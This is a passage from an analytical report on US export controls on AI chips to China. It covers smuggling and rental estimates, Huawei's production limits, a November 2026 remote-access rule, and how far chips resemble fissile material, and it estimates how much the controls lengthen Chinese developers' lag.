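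The H200 decision could have undone much of the earlier policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much computing as an H100, so three million would also exceed China's entire stock at the end of 2025, roughly two million H100-equivalents. But according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, exporters have to show that the sales won't reduce the supply to American customers. In April 2026, Epoch AI was still unsure how much the looser policy would increase legal shipments.

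The November 2026 rule closes a large gap in the earlier controls, under which Chinese companies could rent abroad the chips they could not import. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of compute (roughly 760 H100s). Data centres that already exceed that amount have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where officials saw a risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American-owned.

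### Smuggling and rental

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 went missing or were diverted, but nobody knows how many others escaped notice. A separate Epoch AI estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sold, gave a broadly similar total. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

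That total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who say the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. If each new model still came out three months behind the frontier, Moonshot's average lag over each release cycle would rise from six months to nine.

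Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, has missed its planned November release. One source blamed this partly on American safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released a model a quarter of the size, with a design that it says compensates for the smaller size. If that is true, the shortage of computing power has set Z.ai back less than the delay suggests.

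### China's own chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, since the newest Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI therefore estimates Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

The tightest constraint on Huawei's chip output is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's chips in 2026 use slower memory instead, and about a third use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 chips. If Huawei had to rely on it alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. After that, the larger problem is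 that each chip is weaker, because SMIC can't match TSMC's manufacturing.

Software is another difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Running models on Chinese chips is easier than training on them. The Information reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 would run on Huawei's latest chips, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train some. The minutes of Liang's meeting rate Huawei's large systems more highly than Epoch AI does, as comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, but also name production capacity as the main constraint.

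### How far chips resemble fissile material

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the analogy between AI training and uranium enrichment "highly suggestive", because advanced AI chips are rare and costly. Both inputs also come from a few very expensive plants, and large facilities that use them are hard to hide. For example, Epoch AI estimated the size of Huawei's Horinger site partly from satellite images.

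The main difference between fissile material and compute is that a bomb needs a fixed minimum, whereas more compute always helps. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a state without enough can't build one. The chips smuggled into China amounted to about 3% of the world's AI compute, which was only about as much as xAI had. The same share of the world's fissile material would be enough for a large arsenal. A small leak is therefore much less serious for chip controls than for nuclear ones. But chip controls can only delay a rival's AI or make it worse, not prevent the rival from building any.

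Chips also lose their value much faster than fissile material. Plutonium made in the 1960s still works in a bomb, while an AI developer has to replace its chips every few years to stay competitive. Each new generation gives a supplier another chance to restrict a rival. But better methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability, as GPT-3's falling cost shows, so the controls can't deny a rival that capability for long. The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb has fallen far less.

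Chips are harder to police as well. Nvidia sells millions of them a year to ordinary businesses, and customers can use them from another continent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on somebody being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and prevent remote access, but provide no means of doing so. The November rule makes some remote access illegal, but officials still have to detect it.

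### How much of the lag comes from the controls

Liang's minutes are the most striking evidence for the controls, since they attribute every difference from American developers in talent, models and applications to compute. The transcript is less clear-cut, because in it Liang says the gap in the later stages of training is mainly in high-quality data, which takes time to produce and has little to do with money or chips. Liang also says that exploratory research needs very few chips.

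The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei has virtually no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, and that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. The second claim seems overstated, because by Epoch AI's figures a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's 2026 output. Still, that is far more than Huawei plans.

Four years of chip controls have not visibly widened the gap between Chinese and American models, though the gap might have closed without them. Chinese developers have smuggled chips, rented them and learned to use them efficiently, and a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle notes that distillation could undercut the controls further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* accepts that denying chips encourages smuggling, home-grown chip supplies and methods that need less compute.

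A lack of money would hold many Chinese developers back even without chip controls. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised about $7.4 billion, roughly 15% of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The controls matter more for companies such as Alibaba, which could afford many more chips than they can legally buy.

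If Chinese developers would have had two or three times as much compute without the controls, the formula implies that the controls have added roughly three to six months to their lag. This is a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, but it is large compared with the measured gap of three to ten months. Strictly enforcing the remote-access rule could lengthen the lag further, especially before about 2028, while Huawei has too little memory to make replacements for the chips that Chinese companies now rent.
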